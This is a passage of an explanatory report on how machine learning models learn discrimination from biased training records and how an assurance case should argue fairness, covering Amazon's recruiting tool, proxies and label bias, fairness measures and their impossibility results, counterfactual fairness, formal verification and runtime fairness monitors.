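# Discrimination learned from training data, and how an assurance case should address it

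## What models learn from biased records, and what an assurance case is

Employers, banks and hospitals use machine learning models to help decide whom to interview, lend to or treat first. Engineers usually build these models from records of earlier decisions and outcomes. If people of one sex or ethnic group fared worse in those records for bad reasons, the model can carry the pattern into new decisions. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers first wrote assurance cases to argue that systems were safe. This report is about how an assurance case should address discrimination that a model has learned from its data.

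### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 a team at Amazon began writing programs to review resumes and score each applicant from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with the work. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past resumes. Amazon had received those resumes over ten years, mostly from men.

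By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the scores for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. A resume scored lower if it contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and so did graduates of two women's colleges. Skills that most IT applicants shared, such as writing code in various languages, had little effect on the score. Verbs more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured", raised it. Engineers edited the programs to treat the terms they had found neutrally, but this did not guarantee that the programs were free of similar patterns. By early 2017 the company had disbanded the team.

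Dastin's sources were anonymous, and Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations. Gender bias was also not the only problem, as the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Dastin does not report exactly which outcome the models had to predict, so an outsider cannot reconstruct how they learned the pattern. Goodman's article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, offers a plausible general explanation: a program that looks for resumes like those in its training data is almost bound to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce.

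Still, the penalty on "women's" is a very clear example of a discriminatory correlation. This is a statistical link that a model learns between the outcome and a protected attribute, or something that reveals that attribute, and that nobody could justify using for the decision at hand. Captaining a women's chess club is no weaker evidence of programming ability than captaining any other chess club.

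### How training turns a record into a rule

Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, write each training example as a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is what the developer knows about a case, such as the words on a resume, and yᵢ is the label, the recorded outcome the model has to predict. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels across the examples as a whole. The trained model then uses those numbers to predict outcomes for people whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

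A model can learn any regularity in its training data that helps to predict the label. If interviewers used to reject good candidates who mentioned women's societies, then such a mention predicts rejection. The training procedure does not distinguish this regularity from a legitimate one, such as the link between programming experience and a job offer.

Developers normally hold back some of the records and test the model on them, which catches a model that has only memorised its examples. This test does not detect prejudice in the labels, because the same interviewers produced the held-back records. If a screener agrees with 95% of those records, that figure measures how often it matches past decisions, not whether those decisions were good.

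The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, warns in its guidance on AI that deleting the protected attribute from the inputs will not necessarily prevent discrimination, because other inputs often act as proxies. A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected attribute without being one itself. If more women than men in some sector work part-time, a model that uses working hours to recommend redundancies may discriminate by sex even if sex is not an input. The ICO adds that this can happen in any statistical model but is more likely with machine learning, because these models use more inputs and can find complicated combinations of them that act as proxies. A combination of forty innocuous verbs, for example, is much harder to search for than the single word "women's", which Amazon's engineers could look for.

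### Four ways in

It matters how discrimination entered a model, because a cure for one cause can be useless against another.

A model may be trained with past decisions as its labels. The ICO gives the example of a bank that used to refuse women's loan applications more often out of prejudice. A model trained on those decisions is likely to repeat the pattern, and more records of the same kind would only make it reproduce the loan officers' decisions more closely. This is the simplest form of label bias, a systematic difference, by group, between the recorded outcome and what it is meant to represent.

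A developer can also choose a poor label even when every record is accurate. Burr and Leslie ask whether a model for children's social care should define "at risk" as "entered care within six months of a visit from child protective services". Whether a child enters care depends on the danger at home, but also on whether the family gets a visit and what social workers and courts then decide. If officials watch some communities more closely than others, children in equal danger will get different labels, even if no official acted from prejudice. The ICO similarly warns that a target such as the "best candidate" for a job can contain assumptions about gender or race.

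A model can also discriminate because its training data contains too few records of one group. In another version of the ICO's bank example, fewer women applied for loans in the past, so most of the training records describe men. The algorithm looks for the best overall fit, which follows the patterns that predict repayment among men. Where women's patterns differ, the model may predict lower repayment for women even if the women in the records repaid more often. Collecting more data can help with this problem, unlike with prejudiced labels, and the ICO points out that it may improve both accuracy and equality.

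Finally, the inputs may describe one group less accurately than another. Burr and Leslie discuss diagnostic access bias, which arises because people differ in how near they live to health services, when they can attend and what they can afford. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer tests on file, which can look like good health and lead a model to understate the patient's risk, even if the training label was a perfectly recorded event such as a death. Gaps in access can also make the labels wrong, when the label is a diagnosis that some patients never had the chance to receive.

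One model can have several of these problems at once. Amazon's records contained few women, and if the labels came from earlier hiring decisions, the records also reflected recruiters' opinions of those women.

### Which correlations the law forbids

A protected attribute is a characteristic that the law forbids or limits as a basis for treating people differently. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* covers nine: sex, race, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Race includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins.

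Direct discrimination, under section 13 of the Act, means treating someone less favourably than others "because of a protected characteristic". An employer whose screening model takes sex as an input and subtracts points for women would likely be discriminating directly. Section 13 lets a defendant justify less favourable treatment as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim only if the characteristic is age.

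Indirect discrimination, under section 19, concerns rules that look neutral. According to Acas, Britain's workplace advisory service, it occurs when an employer applies the same rule or practice to all staff but this leaves people who share a protected characteristic worse off. It need not be intentional. For any characteristic the section covers, the defendant can justify the rule by showing that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". A court would apply this test to the redundancy model that counts working hours. It is less clear how a court would class the penalty on the word "women's". Formally the rule applies to everyone's resume, but it would penalise hardly any man's, which brings it close to treatment because of sex.

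Under the justification test, a gap between groups does not settle whether a correlation is discriminatory. Scores on a programming exercise might differ on average between the men and women in one pool of applicants and still be a good reason to hire a programmer. It is hard to see how frequent use of the verb "executed" could be one. Many inputs fall between these two. Working hours may affect how a firm can staff a project, but they also reflect who looks after children, so a model can give them more weight than the staffing reason supports. Separating the acceptable part of such a correlation from the rest requires knowledge of the job and the law as well as the training data.

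### Four fairness measures

A fairness measure is a number that compares a model's decisions or errors across groups. Most start from a confusion matrix, a table that compares the model's decisions with the labels. In an imaginary screener for a developer post, the decision is whether to shortlist an applicant, and the label marks the applicant as suitable or unsuitable.

| | Label: suitable | Label: unsuitable |
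|---|---|---|
| Model shortlists | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Model rejects | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group is suitable. The screener shortlists 80 suitable and 20 unsuitable men, and 32 suitable and 8 unsuitable women. These numbers give the following values for four measures.

| Measure | Formula | In words | Men | Women |
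|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | share of all applicants on the shortlist | 50% | 40% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of unsuitable applicants on the shortlist | 20% | 16% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | share of the shortlist that is unsuitable | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | share of suitable applicants on the shortlist | 80% | 64% |

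The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, the number of unsuitable people the model picked. The false positive rate divides that number by everyone who was unsuitable, and the false discovery rate divides it by everyone the model picked. An employer who cares about wasted interviews will look at the false discovery rate, which is the same for men and women with this screener. A suitable woman has more reason to care about the true positive rate, which is her chance of getting an interview. It is 64% for suitable women and 80% for suitable men.

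*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) defines statistical parity as equal selection rates and predictive equality as equal false positive rates. How an error affects a person depends on what the model is used for. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, whereas in a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, it gives a high-risk score to someone who would not reoffend.

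Three of the four measures also treat the label as correct. If the label "suitable" came from managers who underrated women, a model that copied those managers exactly would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for both sexes, so it would look flawless. The selection rate does not use the label, so it could still show a gap, but not whether the gap was justified.

### The assurance case

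Assurance cases come from industries in which a failure can kill many people, where they are usually called safety cases. The ICO's *Annexe 5*, part of the regulator's guidance on explaining AI decisions, lists British regulations and standards on safety cases for offshore installations, railways, nuclear plants and defence equipment. Burr and Leslie trace Goal Structuring Notation, one of the main ways of diagramming assurance cases, to the University of York in the 1990s. Under the older style of regulation, engineers had to build a thing in a prescribed way, and an inspector checked that they had done so. With an assurance case, the developer must state what property the system needs in its own setting and argue that the system has it. This suits machine learning, where there is seldom an agreed method for an inspector to check against.

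The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022, part 2 of the 15026 series), defines an assurance case as an "auditable artefact that provides a convincing and sound argument for a claim", based on tangible evidence and in a given context. "Sound" has its logical meaning here, which is that the conclusion follows from the premises and the premises are all true. Taken literally, this is more than any statistical test of a model can establish. Burr and Leslie regard every assurance case as defeasible, meaning that new evidence or a good objection can overturn it, and they see this as a strength because it invites scrutiny. The standard also allows for doubt, since the argument is supposed to state its own uncertainties. In practice, the defeasible reading is the one a fairness case can satisfy.

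To illustrate these parts, suppose the employer retrains the imaginary screener and tests it again. This time the screener shortlists 78 of 100 suitable men and 38 of 50 suitable women.

The claim is the statement to be shown, here that the screener's true positive rate for women is within five percentage points of its rate for men. The context specifies the version of the screener, the developer post, the applicants and the definition of "suitable" that the claim refers to. The evidence is the test report, with rates of 78% and 76%. Under the standard, each item of evidence should consist of the artefact together with its scope, its uncertainty and the assumptions behind it. The uncertainty in this report is considerable because the test included only 50 suitable women. A different decision about two of them would have widened the gap to six points, which is more than the claim allows.

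The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It depends on a warrant, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim. People tend to leave the warrant out. Burr and Leslie give the example of hearing a knock at the door and concluding that your friend has very likely arrived. The inference is poor until you add the warrant, which is that you were expecting your friend at this hour.

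Burr and Leslie then make the same point about fairness. If a team adjusts a classifier after training so that its outputs no longer correlate with a protected attribute, the test results alone do not support the claim that the model treats groups fairly. Someone must also justify the adjustment, and the notion of fairness behind it, for this use. As a warrant, they suggest that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose the adjustment after deliberation. That may not be enough, since a panel can deliberate carefully and still choose a measure that misses the harm in question. But a written warrant at least gives critics a specific claim to challenge.

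The warrant for the screener has to establish that the 150 suitable people in the test resemble the suitable people who will apply, that the label means the same for women as for men, and that equal true positive rates are the right goal for shortlisting. One could defend that goal by arguing that the worst thing a screener can do is turn away someone who could do the job.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the link between them. Engineers often phrase it as an "unless". Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, give an example from small drones: the battery holds enough charge to complete the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. In another of their examples, a learned model's evidence about safe wind conditions fails if the training data left out the local wind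 patterns around tall buildings. Nearly the same defeater applies when the training data under-represents a group of applicants.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters into three types by their target, and all three are easy to construct for the screener. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, for instance a month of live results in which suitable women reached the shortlist far less often than suitable men. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance a discovery that the assessors who marked applicants as suitable could see their names. An undercutting defeater challenges the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence is sound, for instance if the test used applicants for junior posts and the employer now wants the screener for senior ones. *Assurance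 2.0* (2020) has only two kinds, and uses "undercutting" for any case in which the evidence is too weak for the confidence required.

*Assurance 2.0* recommends a deliberate search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt one's own case, to counter confirmation bias. People who have built a system and want to release it will easily find support for it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and concluded that a defeater needs a stated rationale and scope, since otherwise nobody can evaluate or rebut it. "The data might be biased" states neither. A team can investigate a more specific defeater, such as "The suitability labels from 2019 to 2022 may understate women's performance, because a single manager assigned them."

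### Why "the system is fair" is not yet a claim

Burr and Leslie reject "This decision support tool is fair" as the top-level claim of an assurance case because it doesn't specify which notion of fairness the team has in mind. Similarly, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing templates for autonomous systems, find "the system is adequately safe" too vague for evidence to support or refute. They call the step that gives part of a claim a more precise definition "concretion".

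Without that step, the employer and a rejected applicant could draw opposite conclusions from the imaginary screener's first set of results, even though they agreed on the arithmetic. The employer could call the screener fair because its false discovery rates were equal, while the applicant could call it unfair because its true positive rates differed by 16 points. The employer cannot always avoid this dispute by promising equality on every measure, since some of the measures conflict.

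ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), which sets out the vocabulary for the 15026 series, defines a claim as a true-false statement about limits on the values of "an unambiguously defined property", with further limits on uncertainty, the period for which the claim applies and the conditions. "Fair" is not such a property. A closer version would be that, during 2027, for applicants to developer posts at the London office, version 3 of the screener has a true positive rate (the share of suitable applicants it passes) for women no more than five percentage points below its rate for men. "Suitable" would mean that two assessors who did not know the applicant's sex both judged the applicant fit for the post. A tester could test that claim once the team had added how sure it needs to be. Published argument patterns, which are reusable templates of claims, can help a team with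 the wording.

A system can satisfy a narrow fairness claim and still treat people badly. Statistical parity is especially easy to game. As Kaas and colleagues observe, a developer can meet it on paper by artificially selecting people from the disadvantaged group, whether or not they are the right people to select. The ICO remarks that a shortlisting measure leaves out the terms of employment on offer and whether the candidates suit the job. A fairness case therefore needs other claims alongside the numerical one. *Annexe 5* suggests one such claim, that "target variables or their measurable proxies do not reflect underlying structural biases or discrimination". For the screener, this claim is about how the assessors decided who was suitable, so comparing the screener's output with their verdicts cannot support it.

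## What mathematics shows about learned discrimination

Several facts about learned discrimination follow from arithmetic and hold for any system. The example of a hypothetical employer shows how a model can discriminate by gender even when its data has no gender column.

### The career gap

Suppose 500 qualified people applied to this employer, 250 men and 250 women. Past managers hired 80% of the men and 40% of the women, so the record lists 200 men and 100 women as hired. Each application states whether the person has a career gap, meaning a long period out of paid work. 10% of the men and 60% of the women have one. The managers ignored gaps and, within each sex, hired people with and without one at the same rate.

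The employer trains a model to predict the managers' decisions. If sex is an input, the model predicts an 80% chance of hiring for men and 40% for women, and a cut-off at 50% selects all the men and none of the women. The developer therefore removes sex, which leaves the career gap as the only input.

| | Men | Women | Total | Hired by past managers | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap | 25 | 150 | 175 | 20 men + 60 women = 80 | 46% |
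| No career gap | 225 | 100 | 325 | 180 men + 40 women = 220 | 68% |

The model now predicts a 46% chance of being hired for applicants with a gap and 68% for those without. With the same cut-off, it selects everyone without a gap, which means 90% of the qualified men and 40% of the qualified women. The gap doesn't affect who can do the job, since every applicant can, and it didn't influence the managers. It predicts hiring only because 86% of applicants with a gap are women.

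Selecting everyone would be the right decision, but it matches the record in only 300 of 500 cases, or 60%. The gap rule matches it in 315 cases, or 63%: the 220 people without a gap whom the managers hired, and the 95 people with a gap whom they rejected. An algorithm that maximises agreement with the record will therefore choose the gap rule. All of the improvement comes from telling men and women apart. Within either sex, the rule is useless for predicting what the managers did, because it selects the same share of the people they hired as of the people they rejected (90% for men and 40% for women).

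Deleting the gender column raised women's selection rate from zero to 40%, but accuracy against the record fell from 70% to 63%. Any other input that reveals sex would help the model recover some of that accuracy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, describe the extreme case, in which no combination of features occurs in both groups, so the features identify the group perfectly.

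### What biased labels hide

Everyone the gap rule selected was qualified, but it wrongly rejected 150 women and 25 men. Suppose a tester checks the rule against the managers' decisions. The rule selected 100 women, of whom the managers had hired 40, so 60% of the selected women look like mistakes. It selected 225 men, of whom the managers had hired 180, so only 20% of the selected men look like mistakes. Judged by these false discovery rates, the rule seems to favour women by selecting weaker candidates, and a tester who believed this might make it harder for women to be selected.

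Other measures do show a disparity. The selection rates are 90% and 40%, and so are the true positive rates against the record. But none of these measures can establish that the labels are at fault. A second employer could have an identical set of records, but with managers who judged everyone correctly because only 200 of the men and 100 of the women could do the job. Training on those records produces the same model, and every fairness measure has the same value at both employers. No calculation on the records can therefore distinguish the biased managers from the accurate ones, however many records there are. Detecting label bias requires evidence from outside the records, such as a fresh assessment of rejected applicants by people who do not know their sex.

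A team without such an assessment can at least work out how much label bias would overturn its findings. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) develops this kind of sensitivity analysis for tools that predict reoffending, where the label is a new arrest but the outcome of interest is a new offence. The method also works for the gap rule. Suppose the men's labels are correct, but the managers wrongly rejected 25 of the 150 women they turned down. The model may have selected all 25 of those women or none of them, so the true share of good choices among its 100 selected women is between 40% and 65%, compared with 80% for men. If the managers wrongly rejected more than 40 women, the data no longer show that the selected women are weaker than the selected men.

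The method gives a team a threshold, not an estimate of how many wrongful rejections there were. Fogliato and colleagues stress that the observed data generally cannot rule out even the extreme cases without further assumptions. The threshold provides a specific defeater, namely that the finding fails if the managers wrongly rejected more than 40 women. Someone who knows how those managers worked can then say whether that is plausible.

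Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, found that label bias can reverse the result of a fairness test on real hiring decisions. Their data came from a field experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 invented resumes to 13,371 American job openings, varying the applicant's age while keeping skill and experience comparable. Employers called back 19% of the young applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones. Sariola and colleagues applied a common remedy, deleting older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate, and then trained models to predict the callbacks.

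Measured against the employers' actual decisions, one of these models had a false positive rate 3.1 percentage points lower for young applicants, as if the remedy had overcorrected and the model now favoured older people. The researchers then corrected the test labels by estimating how much each applicant's chance of a callback depended on age and switching the outcomes that age had most likely decided, until the two groups had equal callback rates. Measured against the corrected labels, the same model's false positive rate was 4.2 points higher for young applicants. For a neural network, the gap against the corrected labels was 9.5 points.

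This correction relied on the age groups being equally qualified, which the experiment ensured by design. An employer can't assume the same about the people in its own files. The corrected labels are also estimates, since nobody can know how well an invented applicant would have done the job. Still, the result is hard to dismiss, because the gap changed sign while the model stayed the same.

### Why fairness measures conflict

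Even with perfect labels, fairness measures can conflict. Let p be a group's true rate, the share of its members who are suitable. TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of suitable people among the people the model selects, or 1 minus the false discovery rate.

As a share of the whole group, the suitable people whom the model selects come to p × TPR, and the unsuitable people whom it selects come to (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of unsuitable to suitable selections is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore (1 − p) × FPR = p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV, and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives:

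FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different values of p, the formula implies that their false positive rates differ. Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.7, and each group has 1,000 people.

| | Group with p = 0.5 | Group with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people | 500 | 300 |
| Suitable people selected (TPR = 0.7) | 350 | 210 |
| All people selected (PPV = 0.7) | 500 | 300 |
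| Unsuitable people selected | 150 of 500 | 90 of 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this formula to prove that a yes/no classifier cannot in general have equal PPVs and equal error rates when the true rates differ. This conflict has arisen in practice with COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, and with a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam. The formula allows exceptions if the true rates are equal or if the model makes no false positives, so that the FPR is zero for everyone.

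Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, such as an estimated probability that someone will reoffend. They considered three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 60% of people with a score of 0.6 turn out positive. The second is that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who turn out negative. All three can hold only if the groups have the same true rate of positives or the data allow perfect prediction.

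Suppose the positives in a group have an average score of y and the negatives an average score of x. If p is the share of positives, the group's average score is p × y + (1 − p) × x, and calibration makes this equal to p. If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only if x = 0 and y = 1. Prediction is then perfect, because every positive has a score of one and every negative a score of zero.

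A developer accused of unequal error rates may reply that the theorem makes them unavoidable. This reply holds only if the true rates differ, and label bias can make equal rates look different in the data. In the career-gap example, the recorded rates are 80% for men and 40% for women, but the true rates are equal. The first exception therefore applies, and all of these measures can be satisfied at once, for example by selecting everyone. An assurance case that uses the theorem to justify a gap therefore needs separate evidence about the labels.

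If the true rates do differ, Chouldechova's options are to let the true positive rates, the false positive rates or the PPVs differ too. To bring the first group's false positive rate down from 30% to 12.9% while keeping its PPV at 0.7, the model would have to cut that group's true positive rate from 70% to 30%. More than half of the suitable people it used to select would no longer be selected. Letting the PPVs differ may be less drastic. With a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, the PPVs are 78% and 60%. A selection then means something different in each group, and a manager who notices may start to trust selected people from the second group less.

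### Why a checklist does not certify fairness

Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that passing any finite checklist of fairness measures does not certify that a model is fair. Each measure compares an average in one group with the same average in the other. A finite number of averages can agree while the groups' data still differ, and then some measure not on the list will detect the difference. This holds even when the true rates are equal.

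The theorem counts every difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, including harmless ones, so it does not show that every model mistreats somebody. Well-chosen measures reduce the largest difference that can remain, and Smola and Smola note that a finite set of tests can certify some restricted families of measures completely. An assurance case therefore cannot infer "the model is fair" from "the model passed these six tests", but the theorem does not affect a claim about one named measure.

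Smola and Smola also examine a more ambitious alternative to deleting columns, transforming all the inputs so that they no longer carry any information about the group. Developers hope that any model built on the transformed inputs will then be fair. Smola and Smola show that if the transformed inputs look the same in both groups, overall and among people with the same outcome, and the true rates of that outcome differ between the groups, then the inputs cannot help to predict the outcome at all.

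Discrimination can be partly removed, but this limits how much predictive signal a decision can keep. For a yes/no decision, predictive signal is the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR). The gap in selection rates between groups, plus the larger of their gaps in TPR and FPR, must be at least the predictive signal times the difference in the groups' true rates. If the true rates differ by 20 points and the signal is 40 points, the sum must be at least 8 points. In tests on three datasets, methods designed to produce fair inputs all stayed within this limit, and most kept much less signal than it allows.

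### How much room there is for compromise

Few employers need fairness measures to be exactly equal across groups, and several researchers have replied that approximate compromises are often possible. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let each measure differ between groups by a few points. For accuracy and the two error rates, they derive a formula for the share of all combinations of error rates that stay within this tolerance. If the true rates differ by d and the tolerance is g, the share is 4g/d − 4g²/d². With true rates of 30% and 50% and a tolerance of five points, the share is 75%.

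That figure makes compromise look easier than it is. It includes every mathematically possible combination of error rates, even those of models no better than a coin toss, and it uses accuracy, although the harder conflict involves PPV. A tolerance of five points is not enough in the example above, where the PPVs are near 0.7, but it can be enough for a more precise model. If the TPR is 70% in both groups and the PPVs are 90% and 85%, the false positive rates are 7.8% and 5.3%, so every measure is within five points. This fits the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, who showed that nearly satisfying their conditions requires nearly equal true rates or nearly perfect prediction. How near depends on the tolerance, and five points can leave useful room for compromise.

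Bell and colleagues also looked for compromises in five real datasets, using PPV and both error rates. The results depended heavily on the difference in true rates. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where boys and girls had almost the same rate, they found a suitable selection whatever share of students they selected. For the German exam, where the rates were 27% for rural and 9% for urban students, they found none. For the Ukrainian language exam, where the outcome was rare, a gap of six percentage points between the sexes was enough to rule out every selection.

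However, their search used the true outcomes. It shows that a balanced selection exists, but a model that predicts outcomes from the inputs may not find it. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, present a more practical method that adjusts a trained model's outputs. In their experiments, it improved selection rates, error rates and predictive values together, with little loss of performance.

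Other replies change the problem that the theorems address. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) asks for calibration of the scores and equal error rates only for the yes/no decisions that a cut-off produces from them. The theorems apply to a single output, so both conditions can be met together, though suitable scores do not always exist. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that people respond to decision rules, for example by training for a job they now have a chance of getting. The true rates can therefore change with the rule, and a designer can sometimes find a rule under which PPVs and error rates are both equal.

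Before training a model, an employer can use these results, together with the true rates and the tolerances, to work out which sets of claims are worth attempting and which ones no model of realistic accuracy could satisfy.

### Counterfactual fairness

The measures so far compare groups, while counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, concerns the individual. A model is counterfactually fair if its decision about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. This goes further than a matched-input test, which changes only the sign of group membership in an application. If being a woman led to an applicant's career gap, she might have had no gap as a man, and the model must make the same decision in both cases.

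Working out what the counterfactual man's application would look like requires a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about which characteristics influence which others and how. In the standard definition, the causal model also contains background variables that stay the same when the group changes. One infers these variables from the person's actual data, changes the group, recalculates everything the group influences, and runs the decision model on the result.

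The career-gap example shows how much depends on the assumptions. Consider the 150 women with a gap, all of whom the model rejects.

- Suppose everyone has a hidden tendency to take time out, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Men take a gap if their number is below 0.1 and women if it is below 0.6. Of the 150 women, 25 would still have a gap as men, and the other 125 would pass the screen.
- Suppose instead that chance decides afresh whether the counterfactual man takes a gap, with a probability of 10%. Then about 135 of the women would pass as men.
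- Suppose, finally, that sex has no effect on gaps, and that more women with gaps applied because the employer advertised to mothers returning to work. The same person would have the same gap as a man, and the model would be counterfactually fair.

All three stories fit the same 500 records. A randomised experiment could rule out some stories about causes, but even then nobody observes the same person as both a man and a woman. Fogliato and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind causal approaches are often untestable and can lead to wrong conclusions if they are false. One response is to vary the assumptions and see how much the answer changes, as *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) does for several kinds of bias in the data.

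Counterfactual fairness also rules out any influence of the group on the decision, including influence through inputs that an employer has good reason to use. If discrimination at university has left some women with less programming experience, a model that counts experience will fail the test. Whether it should fail is a moral and legal question outside the scope of the causal model. A claim of counterfactual fairness is conditional on the causal model, so the assurance case has to present the causal model as a separate claim, with evidence for each assumed influence. The third story above would be an obvious one for a reviewer to challenge.

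### What formal verification certifies

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, whereas formal verification aims to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. For fairness, the property is usually individual fairness, which here means that two inputs that differ only in protected attributes must lead to similar outputs. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this as the requirement that, for all unprotected inputs x and all protected values z₁ and z₂, the distance between F(x, z₁) and F(x, z₂) is at most ε, where F is the model and ε is the tolerance.

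A verifier typically takes two copies of the model, gives both the same x but different protected values, and translates each layer of the network into arithmetic constraints. It adds the constraint that the outputs differ by more than ε, then runs a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the constraints. Any solution it finds is a concrete pair of people whom the model treats differently. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the model has the property for every x in the range.

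Some verifiers save time by calculating with ranges. They start from the lowest and highest value of each input and work out bounds for every unit, layer by layer. These bounds always contain the true values but are often too wide. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, give a tiny network in which this method puts the lowest possible output at −1.8. The output could reach that value only if two units were at their maximum at the same time, which no input can cause. A model may therefore be fair even when such a method fails to certify it.

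A more serious limit of a certificate is that a correct proof of individual fairness does not rule out discrimination through proxies. The career-gap model has no gender column, so two applications that differ only in gender are the same input and always get the same output. A verifier would immediately certify the model as individually fair, even though it selects 90% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women.

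A developer can strengthen the property by also allowing small differences in unprotected inputs, as Ma and colleagues do. If the developer counts people with and without a career gap as similar, the model fails, as it should. But somebody has to decide what counts as similar for every input, and the solver cannot determine the answer. In an assurance case, these choices belong in the warrant, where the people affected can dispute them.

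Verification also takes a lot of computation. Individual fairness must hold across the whole input space, so proving it near one input is not enough. Richer properties take even more computation. Akash and colleagues study how many clearly different outcomes a model can give to otherwise identical people, and checking for k outcomes can take k + 1 copies of the network. Their tool, HyFair, therefore uses a solver to certify the basic property or find a first violation, then searches randomly around that violation for worse ones. On one network trained on American census data, with 90 combinations of protected attributes, the search found inputs for which changing only those attributes produced 19 distinct outcomes, which a pass/fail test would have recorded as a single violation.

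Other current work tries to repair models, train them with a fairness guarantee, or search them for unfairness. ProF, the tool of Ma and colleagues, first trains a network to process similar people alike and then uses a solver to adjust its final layer. The repaired network is provably fair for everyone similar to the people in a chosen repair set. For anyone else, the evidence is experimental. On four benchmark datasets, ProF improved fairness by an average of 96% on the full data, compared with 71% for the best earlier method. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) presents a way to train networks that come with a certificate of individual fairness. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) describes PyFair, which looks for unfair pairs by exploring the network's possible paths. If it explores all of them using an exact translation of the network, it can prove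 that no unfair pairs exist, but according to the paper it does not yet scale well.

*Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) considers what such proofs can contribute to an assurance case. A proof covers every case within its scope, and an outside assessor can obtain one without access to private training data. But it is valid only for the current state of the model. If the employer retrains the screener next month, the proof will describe a model that is no longer in use.

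### Searching for counterexamples in use

When a proof is impractical, a team can look for violations while the system runs. In *Taming the AI Monster*, Baum, Biewer and colleagues propose a monitor that does this for each person the system scores. It needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so it works even if nobody can inspect the model.

The team first writes a "fairness contract", which defines how to measure the distance between two applicants and between two scores, and how far apart the scores may be for applicants at a given distance. For each real applicant, the monitor then generates synthetic ones and subtracts the actual difference in scores from the permitted difference; a negative result is a violation. The search is partly random but tends to move towards synthetic applicants with lower results, and it stops after a set time.

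Baum and colleagues illustrate the monitor with an imaginary doctoral programme that has 4,096 applicants. The monitor issues warnings about three of them, including Alexa, whose score is too low for admission. It has found a synthetic applicant with a much higher score who differs from Alexa only in having attended the university one place lower in the rankings. The staff member who oversees the system discovers that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour. The monitor, which had no data on race, detected an unjustified jump in the scores, and the staff member recognised the university as a possible proxy for race.

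The method would not catch every proxy. If the system steadily marked down applicants from such universities, with no sudden jump between similar people, every pair could satisfy the contract while the groups fared very differently. Baum and colleagues say that the monitor does not cover group unfairness or unfairness that comes from the data. A warning proves that the system breaks the contract for that applicant, but for the other 4,093 applicants the monitor only failed to find a violation before its time ran out.

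## Examining the training data

A developer can look for several causes of discrimination before training a model. Most of these checks need only the training records and a protected attribute for each person. The check for biased labels also needs evidence from outside the records.

### Who is in the data

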